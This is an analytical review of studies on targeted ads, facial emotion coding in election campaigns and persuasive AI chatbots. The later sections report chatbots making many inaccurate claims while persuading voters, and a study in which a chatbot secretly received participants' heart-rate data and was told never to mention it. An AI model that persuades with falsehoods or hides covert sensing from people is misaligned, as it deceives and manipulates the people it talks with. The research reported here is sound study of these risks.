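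*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written ads for consumer products with ads by human experts. One experiment, with 400 people, used ads matched to the personality traits of openness or neuroticism. Participants preferred the AI's ads 51.1 per cent of the time, which is practically a tie. Another experiment, with 800 people, used appeals meant to work on anyone, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity. Participants there preferred the AI's ads 59.1 per cent of the time.

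The tie shows that AI can write personality-matched ads about as well as people can, which would make them much cheaper to produce. It doesn't show that matching helps, because both the AI and human ads were matched. The two experiments also don't establish that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones, because they differed in other ways. The second included images, for example, and Meguellati and colleagues credit part of the AI's success to how well its words and pictures fitted together.

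In some recent studies, researchers assume that personalisation is valuable. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment on ten political topics in which every persuasive AI message was personalised and the neutral control texts were not. Researchers can use this design to compare AI models, but not to measure what personalisation adds.

The paper justifies the choice by citing a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which personalisation supposedly raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent compared with a persuader that lacked personal data. That study tested debates, not one-way messages. Carrella and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, describe an almost identical figure as a comparison with human opponents. If they are right, the figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of debating an AI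 instead of a person.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be better at tailoring. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that their result does not rule this out, and say they expect other experiments to find an advantage for tailoring. But better models can also write better generic messages, so the matching effect would grow only if tailored messages improved faster than generic ones.

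AI messages may also be less persuasive in everyday life than in surveys. The title of a study published in November 2026, which tested this outside a survey, gives the result: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. If AI persuasion as a whole has little effect outside surveys, there is little effect for tailoring to increase.

### Warning people that an ad is targeted

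One proposed defence against tailored ads is to tell people when they see one. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three experiments, using ads from the same collection of UK Facebook ads that Simchon and colleagues had used. They chose participants who were high or low in openness, so that it was clear which ads suited them. Each person rated 15 ads, five mismatched and ten matched. Five of the matched ads came with a pop-up warning that the participant had to close.

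In the last two experiments, the pop-up said the ad seemed to be written in a style tailored to the reader, probably through psychological microtargeting. The ads contained no images, and the researchers removed the advertisers' names. The table shows average persuasiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| People | Mismatched ads | Matched ads with a warning | Matched ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
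| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matched ads kept most of their advantage in the first two experiments and more than half of it in the third. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in the third. Carrella and colleagues still describe it as practically equivalent to zero in all three, because it stayed within the 0.126 points they treated as negligible.

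That limit is large given how small the advantage of matched ads is. In the third experiment, matched ads scored 0.19 points higher than mismatched ones, and the warning reduced this advantage by 0.08 points, or about two-fifths. That reduction is not clearly negligible, although the other two results suggest the true reduction may well be smaller. The experiments show that a warning does not eliminate the advantage, but they leave open whether it reduces it.

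The advantage is also measured against mismatched ads, not against the best single ad. Druckman warns that how persuasive people rate a message can differ from how much it actually persuades them. Carrella and colleagues defend the measure by citing a study in which people who found anti-vaping ads more persuasive were, much later, less inclined to vape. They also acknowledge that a warning might make people less likely to click on or share an ad, even if they still find it persuasive.

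The warning may have been weak because participants had little reason to object to the targeting. They knew that their personality scores came from questionnaires they had filled in themselves. Simchon and colleagues cite research showing that ads can become much less effective when people learn that advertisers used data about them without consent. A warning that explained how a campaign had obtained someone's data might therefore work better than one that only described the ad's style. Some people may also have taken the warning as a recommendation, since it told them that the ad suited them.

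Another approach is to prepare people before they see ads. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that people became better at recognising ads targeted at their personality after being told about their own traits. They did not measure whether recognising an ad made people less likely to be persuaded by it.

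## Reading voters' emotions from faces and posts

The experiments on matched ads sorted people using questionnaires, writing samples or personal details, not by what they were feeling at the time. Some campaigns in Mexico tried to measure feelings directly by filming voters' faces. Software detects many facial movements well, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person feels. Facial movements are more useful for comparing how a whole audience reacts to different ads.

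### Facial coding in Mexican campaigns

In 2012, Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) hired Dan Hill, an American consultant, to help its presidential candidate, Enrique Peña Nieto. Hill's firm, Sensory Logic, does facial coding, which records people's facial movements and interprets them as emotions. Hill told the public broadcaster WGBH that he had captured voters' responses issue by issue. He had also studied Peña Nieto's face during his standard campaign speech to see where the candidate showed the most conviction.

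On the night of a televised debate, Hill coded the faces of 100 voters at a research site in Mexico City. At four in the morning he told party leaders that the left-wing candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, was going to surge and that Josefina Vázquez Mota, the ruling party's candidate, was not worth attacking. They replied that he was "dead wrong". Hill points out in his own article that López Obrador finished 8 points above his pre-debate polling. Vázquez Mota lost a point, and Peña Nieto's lead shrank from 21 points to 6.

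Hill's claim of success for facial coding rests on a single forecast, which he sold and recounts himself. His accounts differ on whether the debate was the first or the second. Weeks of campaigning followed, so López Obrador may have gained for other reasons. Hill doesn't say whether asking the 100 voters which candidate had impressed them would have produced the same forecast. The party's leaders rejected his conclusion, so Peña Nieto's victory is not evidence that the advice helped.

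In June 2015, a camera inside a digital billboard for a congressional candidate filmed people who glanced at it as they crossed the lobby of a Mexico City office building. An algorithm sorted their expressions into emotions such as happiness, anger and fear. They probably did not know this was happening, according to The New York Times' *Neuropolitics, Where Campaigns Try to Read Your Mind*. The aim of such tracking was to adjust a message until voters liked it better. Psicolinea's *The biological citizen*, a commentary on the newspaper's report, adds that a Spanish firm, Emotion Research Lab, said it was coding faces for Mexican candidates at all levels of government.

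The coverage embarrassed the PRI, which by then governed Mexico. According to The Conversation's *Your brain can reveal if you’re rightwing*, the party's leader promised to rely on polls, political intuition and "the old-fashioned way". The article also says the party kept using neuroscience techniques, but it gives no source for this.

Mexican campaigns could also buy brain measurements. Jaime Romano Micha, a neurophysiologist in Mexico City, put electrodes on people's scalps while they watched political ads. He claimed that the signals showed when an ad caught their attention and when they grasped its meaning. But he told the journalist Elizabeth Svoboda that he did not think such recordings could yet enter people's minds (Svoboda, 2018, *The “neuropolitics” consultants who hack voters’ brains*). Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that most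 companies selling such tools exploit people's tendency to find brain measurements more "real" than measurements of behaviour.

Facial expressions are inexpensive to measure because a volunteer needs only a webcam. SCL, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, reportedly used facial analysis to check whether voters meant what they said about candidates.

### From muscle movements to emotion labels

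Most facial coding builds on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It assigns a code, called an action unit, to each visible movement of the facial muscles. Pulling up the corners of the lips, for example, is action unit 12. People originally coded faces by hand, but researchers increasingly use software, as *More than just smiling* explains.

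The software then matches combinations of facial movements to emotions. In Emotion Research Lab's system, raised cheeks and lip corners together count as happiness, while lowered brows and raised upper eyelids count as anger. The firm's founder, Maria Pocovi, told Svoboda that it could measure "six universal emotions, 101 secondary emotions, and eight moods". A 2014 study that Svoboda cites in partial support of the method distinguished only 21 emotions.

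Developers train these systems on labelled faces, but the labels are rarely based on what the person felt. According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, some developers use actors posing emotions, and others use images labelled by trained coders. The software therefore learns which faces people would call angry. Classifiers trained on Reddit comments have the same limitation.

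Whether faces reveal feelings matters less when the face belongs to the candidate. Pocovi described a politician whose uplifting television ad kept doing badly in test screenings. Her analysis found that his face conveyed anger and disgust, and she says viewers responded better once he changed his delivery. Whether he was really angry made no difference, because viewers could only react to how he looked. But a campaign that reads viewers' faces to learn what they felt has to assume that faces reveal feelings.

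### Whether a face shows what someone feels

The review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found the evidence for that assumption weak. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But in a meta-analysis of 47 studies by Durán and Fernández-Dols, people made the expected expression in only 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average, a figure that ranged from 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion.

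The same expression can also have several causes. The "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to show real happiness, but people can make it on purpose when they are unhappy. In one study of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 smiled this way, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time.

Campaigns need to know what share of scowling viewers are angry, which is different from the share of angry viewers who scowl. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it. Suppose that 100 people in an audience of 1,000 are angry and 20 per cent of them scowl, while 5 per cent of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating or the light is bad. Then 20 of the 65 scowling viewers are angry.

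| | Scowl | Do not scowl |
|---|---|---|
| Angry (100) | 20 | 80 |
| Not angry (900) | 45 | 855 |

Only 20 of the 65 scowling viewers, or 31 per cent, are angry. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labelled every scowling viewer angry would be wrong about most of them, and it would miss four-fifths of the angry viewers.

In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested iMotions, a widely used facial analysis program, on 148 Korean adults watching videos that were neutral or meant to make them joyful, anxious or sad. The program's scores agreed closely with those of a trained human rater for joy and moderately for other expressions. But these comparisons only test whether the program describes a face as a person would.

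Choi and colleagues also asked participants how they had felt. In the table, the facial score is for joy in the first row and for any negative expression in the others. The scores are approximate because the published figures are on a logarithmic scale.

| Videos | Typical reported feeling (0–9) | Typical facial score (0–100) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | 6.9 (joy) | 22 | 0.43 |
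| Anxious | 7.0 (fear or anxiety) | 1.7 | 0.28 |
| Sad | 7.3 (sadness) | 0.5 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Neutral | 0.5 (joy) | 0.5 | – |

The sad videos made people feel very sad, but the program detected almost no difference between their facial expressions during those videos and during the neutral ones. A campaign testing a sad ad this way could conclude that it had moved nobody. The researchers suggest that stronger or more personal material might have produced clearer expressions.

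The correlation of 0.28 for anxiety is about as weak as the one between Facebook likes and neuroticism. Using it to sort viewers into a more anxious half and a less anxious half would place only about 59 per cent of them correctly.

The program also misread some people's make-up or eyebrow shape as sadness and naturally large eyes as fear. Choi and colleagues found these errors by checking unusually high scores by hand, a step missing when a billboard in a lobby reads faces, and they removed seven people from the analysis.

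Svoboda tried Emotion Research Lab's software on herself while watching a video of a laughing baby. She reported feeling happy, but the software found almost no happiness in her face. On reflection, she decided that the software was right, because she had been exhausted. She may have been, but if agreement counts as success and disagreement means that the person was mistaken about her own feelings, no result could count against the software.

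Better sensors can extract more information from faces. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025), 110 Israeli students watched short videos meant to arouse disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. Three cameras recorded their faces, including a thermal camera and a near-infrared camera, which could pick up changes such as blood flow. An algorithm identified the type of video correctly about 44 per cent of the time for people it had not been trained on, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The students' own reports matched the intended emotion only 71 per cent of the time, so an algorithm that detected their feelings perfectly would still have misidentified some videos.

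Simhon and colleagues found that how pleasant or intense the videos felt could not fully explain their results. This is evidence that faces reveal something more specific than pleasantness and intensity. But even with the students' heads on a chin rest, the algorithm was wrong more often than right.

Ordinary software does best at telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) tested a program called FaceReader and found that its pleasantness scores correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another. Its scores for arousal, meaning how worked up someone was, did not correlate significantly in either group. A campaign using Brader's findings would still need to tell fear from anger, which are both unpleasant.

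### Testing an ad on an audience

Companies that sell facial coding reply that critics have misunderstood how they use it. Affectiva, one of the largest, calls the criticisms "not relevant" to its technology or to testing how audiences respond to ads. It says that 70 per cent of the world's largest advertisers use its products, but wide use does not show that the products read emotions accurately. A better argument is that its analysts know what viewers were watching, context that a photograph of a scowl lacks. Affectiva also reports finding the same patterns of facial response in more than 13 million videos from over 90 countries. This suggests that people in different countries move their faces in similar ways when they watch similar things, but it does not establish what they feel.

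The company has conceded part of the objection. Its co-founder Rana el Kaliouby told the Daily Herald that "naive mapping" of faces to emotions was "quite dangerous" because it gave wrong results. She added that clients still often ask for an analysis based on Ekman's six basic emotions.

The evidence for the industry's claims is strongest for averages across people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment with 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted the average feelings about each video with high accuracy, though individuals varied greatly.

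Average scores are more reliable than individual ones because individual quirks tend to cancel out. Suppose viewers of one ad have an average smile score of 30 and viewers of another 25, while individual scores typically differ from these averages by 20 points. The table shows how often the weaker ad would get the higher score by chance.

| Viewers per ad | Chance of ranking the ads wrongly |
|---|---|
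| 1 | 43% |
| 12 | 27% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.02% |

One viewer's facial expressions are barely better than chance for choosing between these ads, but the expressions of 400 viewers together are almost conclusive. This is a good reason to use facial coding to find the best single ad for everyone, although a campaign could also ask the 400 people directly.

Reading faces is less useful for tailoring ads. Svoboda explains how consultants apply results from a small panel to voters they never measure. If liberal women over 50 look frightened during an ad about illegal immigration, a campaign can show the ad to millions of similar women. But a panel of 100 people might include only a dozen liberal women over 50, and with 12 viewers per ad, the campaign in this example would choose the wrong ad more than a quarter of the time.

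A larger sample does not remove errors that the software makes about most viewers. If people frown in concentration during a complicated ad, software that classifies frowns as anger will mislabel thousands of them. A face also doesn't show whom a viewer is angry with, so facial coding alone would miss the kind of backlash against a sponsor that Grüning and Schubert found.

### An "emotional vote" in Spain

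None of this shows that facial reactions can predict votes. In *El voto emocional*, Otamendi, Guerras and colleagues (2024) explored whether they could, ahead of Spain's general election of 23 July 2023. In early June they recruited 306 people in Madrid, Seville and Jerez, 77 per cent of them under 25. Each participant looked at pictures of the main party leaders and, later, at party logos. Every picture stayed on screen for five seconds, with a three-second blank before the next to let the person's expression settle.

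A webcam recorded participants' faces, and iMotions software scored seven emotions. The researchers counted joy and surprise as positive and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as negative, and called the result the "emotional vote". Participants also filled in an ordinary survey about how they intended to vote.

Leaders' faces produced stronger reactions than logos. Vox, a far-right party, aroused the most emotion, both positive and negative. Right-wing participants reacted even more negatively to Vox than left-wing ones did. The conservative People's Party (PP) aroused little emotion, yet 37 per cent of participants said they would vote for it, more than for any other party. It also won the most votes in the election, with 33 per cent. Strong facial reactions were therefore a poor guide to which party was most popular.

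The experiment shows that researchers can collect both facial reactions and survey answers from about 25 people every 90 minutes. It can't show whether the reactions reveal anything about votes that the survey missed, because Otamendi and colleagues did not check how participants voted in July. They deleted the data when the study ended, partly to protect people's privacy. They conclude that the experiment demonstrated the validity of their approach because it detected differences between the emotional vote and stated intentions, but such differences would also appear if the facial scores were mostly noise.

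To settle the question, researchers would have to contact the same people after the election and test whether adding facial scores to stated intentions predicted their votes better. Undecided voters would be the most interesting cases, because surveys are least informative about them. The participants would also need to resemble the electorate more closely than a sample of mostly students and other young people.

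Darren Schreiber, a political scientist who has scanned people's brains to study their political attitudes, told Svoboda that it was hard to separate "the hype from the reality" in this field. Some studies have found that automatic reactions predict votes, while others have found that they don't.

### Sensing one person's mood

A campaign can match an ad to a particular person's mood only if it knows that mood before showing the ad. The Mexico City billboard filmed people who were already looking at it, so the campaign could use their reactions to improve a later version but not to choose the ad they had seen.

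Even if a camera read voters' emotions before they saw an ad, the gain would probably be small. In the earlier invented electorate, the fitting ad moves people by 3 points and the other ad by 1. Suppose the more anxious half of voters respond better to the fear ad and the rest to the hope ad. If the camera assigned 59 per cent of people to the correct half, the matching effect would be (0.59 − 0.5) × 2, or 0.18 points. The camera would also have to read people's faces shortly before the ad, because moods change.

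Social media companies are better placed to do this, since they see what people write throughout the day and also deliver the ads. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document about young people's emotions. Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* says the document described how algorithms could detect from posts and interactions when users as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "defeated". Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties* says the analysis covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. The document concerned commercial advertising, but a campaign could use the same information to choose when to show a voter a frightening or reassuring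 message.

Facebook called the newspaper's story misleading and said in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. The data was anonymous and aggregated, but the research had not gone through the company's usual review.

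If that is accurate, Facebook had studied the moods of a large group without offering to find individuals in a particular mood. Advertisers could still use the group patterns to schedule ads without knowing how any one teenager felt, since the document described Monday to Thursday as a time for building confidence and the weekend as a time for broadcasting achievements. Facebook's statement did not deny that its algorithms could identify such feelings, but it did not say how accurate they were. There is reason to doubt them, because readers and language models often misjudge the emotions behind other people's posts. People also choose what to post, so a teenager who feels worthless may not write about it.

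Facebook had already tested whether it could influence what users expressed. In 2012 it secretly altered some users' news feeds. Adam Kramer and colleagues reported in 2014 that emotions were contagious on the site, as Emotional AI Lab's *Emotional AI and Civil Rights* recounts. The experiment caused a scandal, but its effects were tiny. When users saw fewer positive posts from their friends, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers could detect such a small change because the experiment included almost 690,000 people. They counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so some users may have copied the tone of the posts around them without any change in mood.

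## AI chatbots that adapt their arguments to the listener

A chatbot can adapt its arguments to what a voter says during the conversation, whereas a targeted ad relies on a guess made in advance. The campaign therefore doesn't need to know anything about the voter beforehand. Suppose a woman opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks it would close her cousin's café. Once she types this, the language model can address small cafés in its next reply, because it generates each reply from the conversation so far. If she sounds irritated, it can also soften its tone.

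*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debate study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, argues that the effort of profiling people and the lack of dialogue have limited microtargeting, and that language models may remove both obstacles. Chatbots have since proved persuasive in many experiments, often more so than ads or people. But researchers found that having information about the listener contributed little to this advantage.

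### Conversation against a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, as did a control group. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

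Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, further than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 per cent. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

These results show that a conversation is more persuasive than a short message, but they don't show that adapting to the listener is the reason. Over seven exchanges, a model can both answer objections and present far more facts than fit into a 200-word message. A fairer test would compare the conversation with a longer message containing as many facts. In the smaller experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

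### Personal data, training and facts

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving the chatbots personal information about participants. In the simplest, the model saw the participant's initial rating and written explanation for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations, along with each participant's explanation and nine personal details, such as age and party. In the third, a separate program used all this information to choose between possible replies. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no version added more than 1 point.

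This is close to a matching effect, because the comparison chatbot argued for the same positions without the personal data. But it could still respond to what people told it. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a campaign would gain from knowing about someone in advance and exclude what it might gain from adapting during the conversation.

Other changes did more:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
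|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply at each step (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size but differed in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model responds to people. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each step, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o.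 A campaign would not need a leading AI company's help to use this method.

Choosing replies this way is a kind of adaptation, since the scores depended on the conversation so far. But it also led the open models to make more factual claims, so the gain may have come from the extra information.

The researchers also gave the models eight different instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two other instructions come closer to emotional tailoring. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing involves exchanging personal stories without judging the other person. Both moved people less than the instruction just to be as persuasive as possible.

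Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between set-ups. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the randomised result that telling models to use facts made them more persuasive.

The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. But for the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use facts. In the most persuasive set-ups, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

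Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model pushed to produce as many claims as it can may run short of true ones.

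### Chatbots for candidates in three countries

Opinions about policies may be easier to shift than opinions about well-known politicians. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

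The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the candidate being promoted and had more effect on opponents, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opponents were closer to 10 points. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that about a third of the shift persisted at a follow-up.

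These chatbots tailored their answers to participants' political preferences. When Lin and colleagues analysed the first three experiments afterwards, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then compared tailored and untailored chatbots in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026).

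Facts mattered more. Discussing policy worked better than discussing a candidate's personality, and stopping the chatbots from using facts cut their effect by more than half. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the second result may exaggerate the importance of facts, because a model that has to avoid them may also argue badly in other ways.

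The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Voters may be less attentive or more suspicious when a campaign contacts them during an election.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of ads tested in earlier experiments, which had different participants and methods. Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in August 2025. Some people watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others discussed the proposal with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

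On a second issue, chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage moved 13.6 per cent of people, compared with an estimated 5.9 per cent for a video ad. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers estimated its effect using data from an earlier experiment, adjusted to resemble the new sample.

The chatbot wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation, so it had much more time with each person than the ad did. The comparison shows what each format can achieve when people are paid to pay attention, but not how much of the chatbot's lead came from adapting its arguments to each person.

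Unlike the *Levers* experiments, Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage, across all the models they tested, from instructing a model to use information. In their second study, which used models from late 2025, the instruction seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. A campaign can't assume that asking for more facts will make every chatbot more persuasive.

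The researchers had AI models identify ten strategies and rate how strongly each appeared in 4,790 conversations, to find out what the more persuasive ones had in common. People changed their minds more when the chatbot responded directly to their earlier claims or affirmed their concerns and feelings, and less when it rebutted what they said. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference.

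This is some of the best evidence for adaptive persuasion, but the listener's reactions may be shaping the chatbot's strategy rather than the reverse. A chatbot has more to affirm when someone is coming round to its view and more to rebut when someone is resisting. The strategy most strongly linked to persuasion, urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, has the same problem, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the listener seems to agree. Chen and colleagues warn against treating these links as causal. Researchers would have to assign the strategies at random to find out whether they are.

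### Chatbots against expert humans

People can also adapt to a listener, and some do so professionally. If this sensitivity were the key to persuasion, skilled humans should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16,088 text conversations, which covered British policy issues or, for a control group, neutral topics. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

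The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
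|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The study's most informative test limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It could still answer every objection, and its conversations lasted just as many turns, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

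The handicap may also have made it harder for the AI to show understanding. Participants rated how well their partner understood them 6.8 points lower out of 100. But they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned 11.8 points lower each, which suggests that the handicap reduced the information the AI conveyed more than the understanding it showed.

The human persuaders also gained no apparent advantage from fitting the message to the listener. They said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have used stories and listening with people who were harder to convince.

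The researchers told every AI persuader in these conversations to use information, so the study did not compare a factual AI with an emotional one. It shows that an AI that uses many facts is more persuasive than skilled people over text, but it did not test whether an AI that matched its emotional tone to each listener would be even more persuasive.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. They may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to them. If the second explanation is right, an AI could achieve much of the persuasive effect expected from tailoring without knowing which argument suits which person.

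When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns need people to vote as well as agree, and facts seem to matter less for getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. In the first experiment, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a neutral one did, and in the second, 19.7 points more likely.

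The second experiment randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight strategies. Chatbots assigned "emotional activation" were instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. Others were instructed to help people plan when and how to act, lead them through a series of small commitments, or make them imagine regretting that they had done nothing. Two strategies relied on information, one about the issue and the other about the difference one person could make. The last strategy let the chatbot combine any of the others.

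All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were modest. Signing rose by 23.7 points with the combined strategy, 21.2 with planning and 20.6 with small commitments. Information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition. Emotional activation fell somewhere between small commitments and information. Emotional appeals can therefore get people to act, but they were not especially effective compared with the other strategies.

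The combined strategy is the closest of the eight to tailoring, since the chatbot could change its approach to suit the person. But with about 1,000 people in each group, its 2.5-point lead over planning could easily be due to chance. The chatbot may also have done well because it used more techniques on everyone, not because it picked the right one for each person.

The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. Brader's experiments with campaign ads suggested a similar pattern, in which enthusiasm mobilised supporters and fear won over others. Chatbots seem to persuade unconvinced people by informing them, and to increase signing by prompting people who already agree.

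Factual and emotional persuasion are also hard to separate. In a further experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the AI to describe in concrete terms what donations achieve. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers, and participants also rated it as more emotionally stirring. The ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. But facts about a child in need can be moving, so a chatbot that relies on facts can still stir emotion.

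### A chatbot with hidden heart-rate data

In all these experiments, the chatbots could judge how people felt only from their words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot signals from participants' bodies. The 24 participants, recruited through university channels, wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. Each person rated 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media, then picked four they had a clear view on. They discussed each of the four aloud for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite side in replies of no more than two sentences.

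In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell from the equipment which kind of conversation they were having. After the second conversation, an experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils.

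| | Sensing off | Sensing on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1–7) | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Conversations that moved people towards the chatbot's view | 12 of 46 (26%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Conversations that moved people away from it | 6 | 6 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 92% | 68% |

Before disclosure, participants rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 2.17. Across all four conversations, including those after disclosure, sensing was associated with an average extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point agreement scale. Because there were so few participants, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1 point.

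The experiment does not show that the chatbot read emotions correctly. A racing heart can mean anger, excitement or the effort of thinking of a reply within the 50 seconds allowed. Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous and did not check the chatbot's guesses against what people felt.

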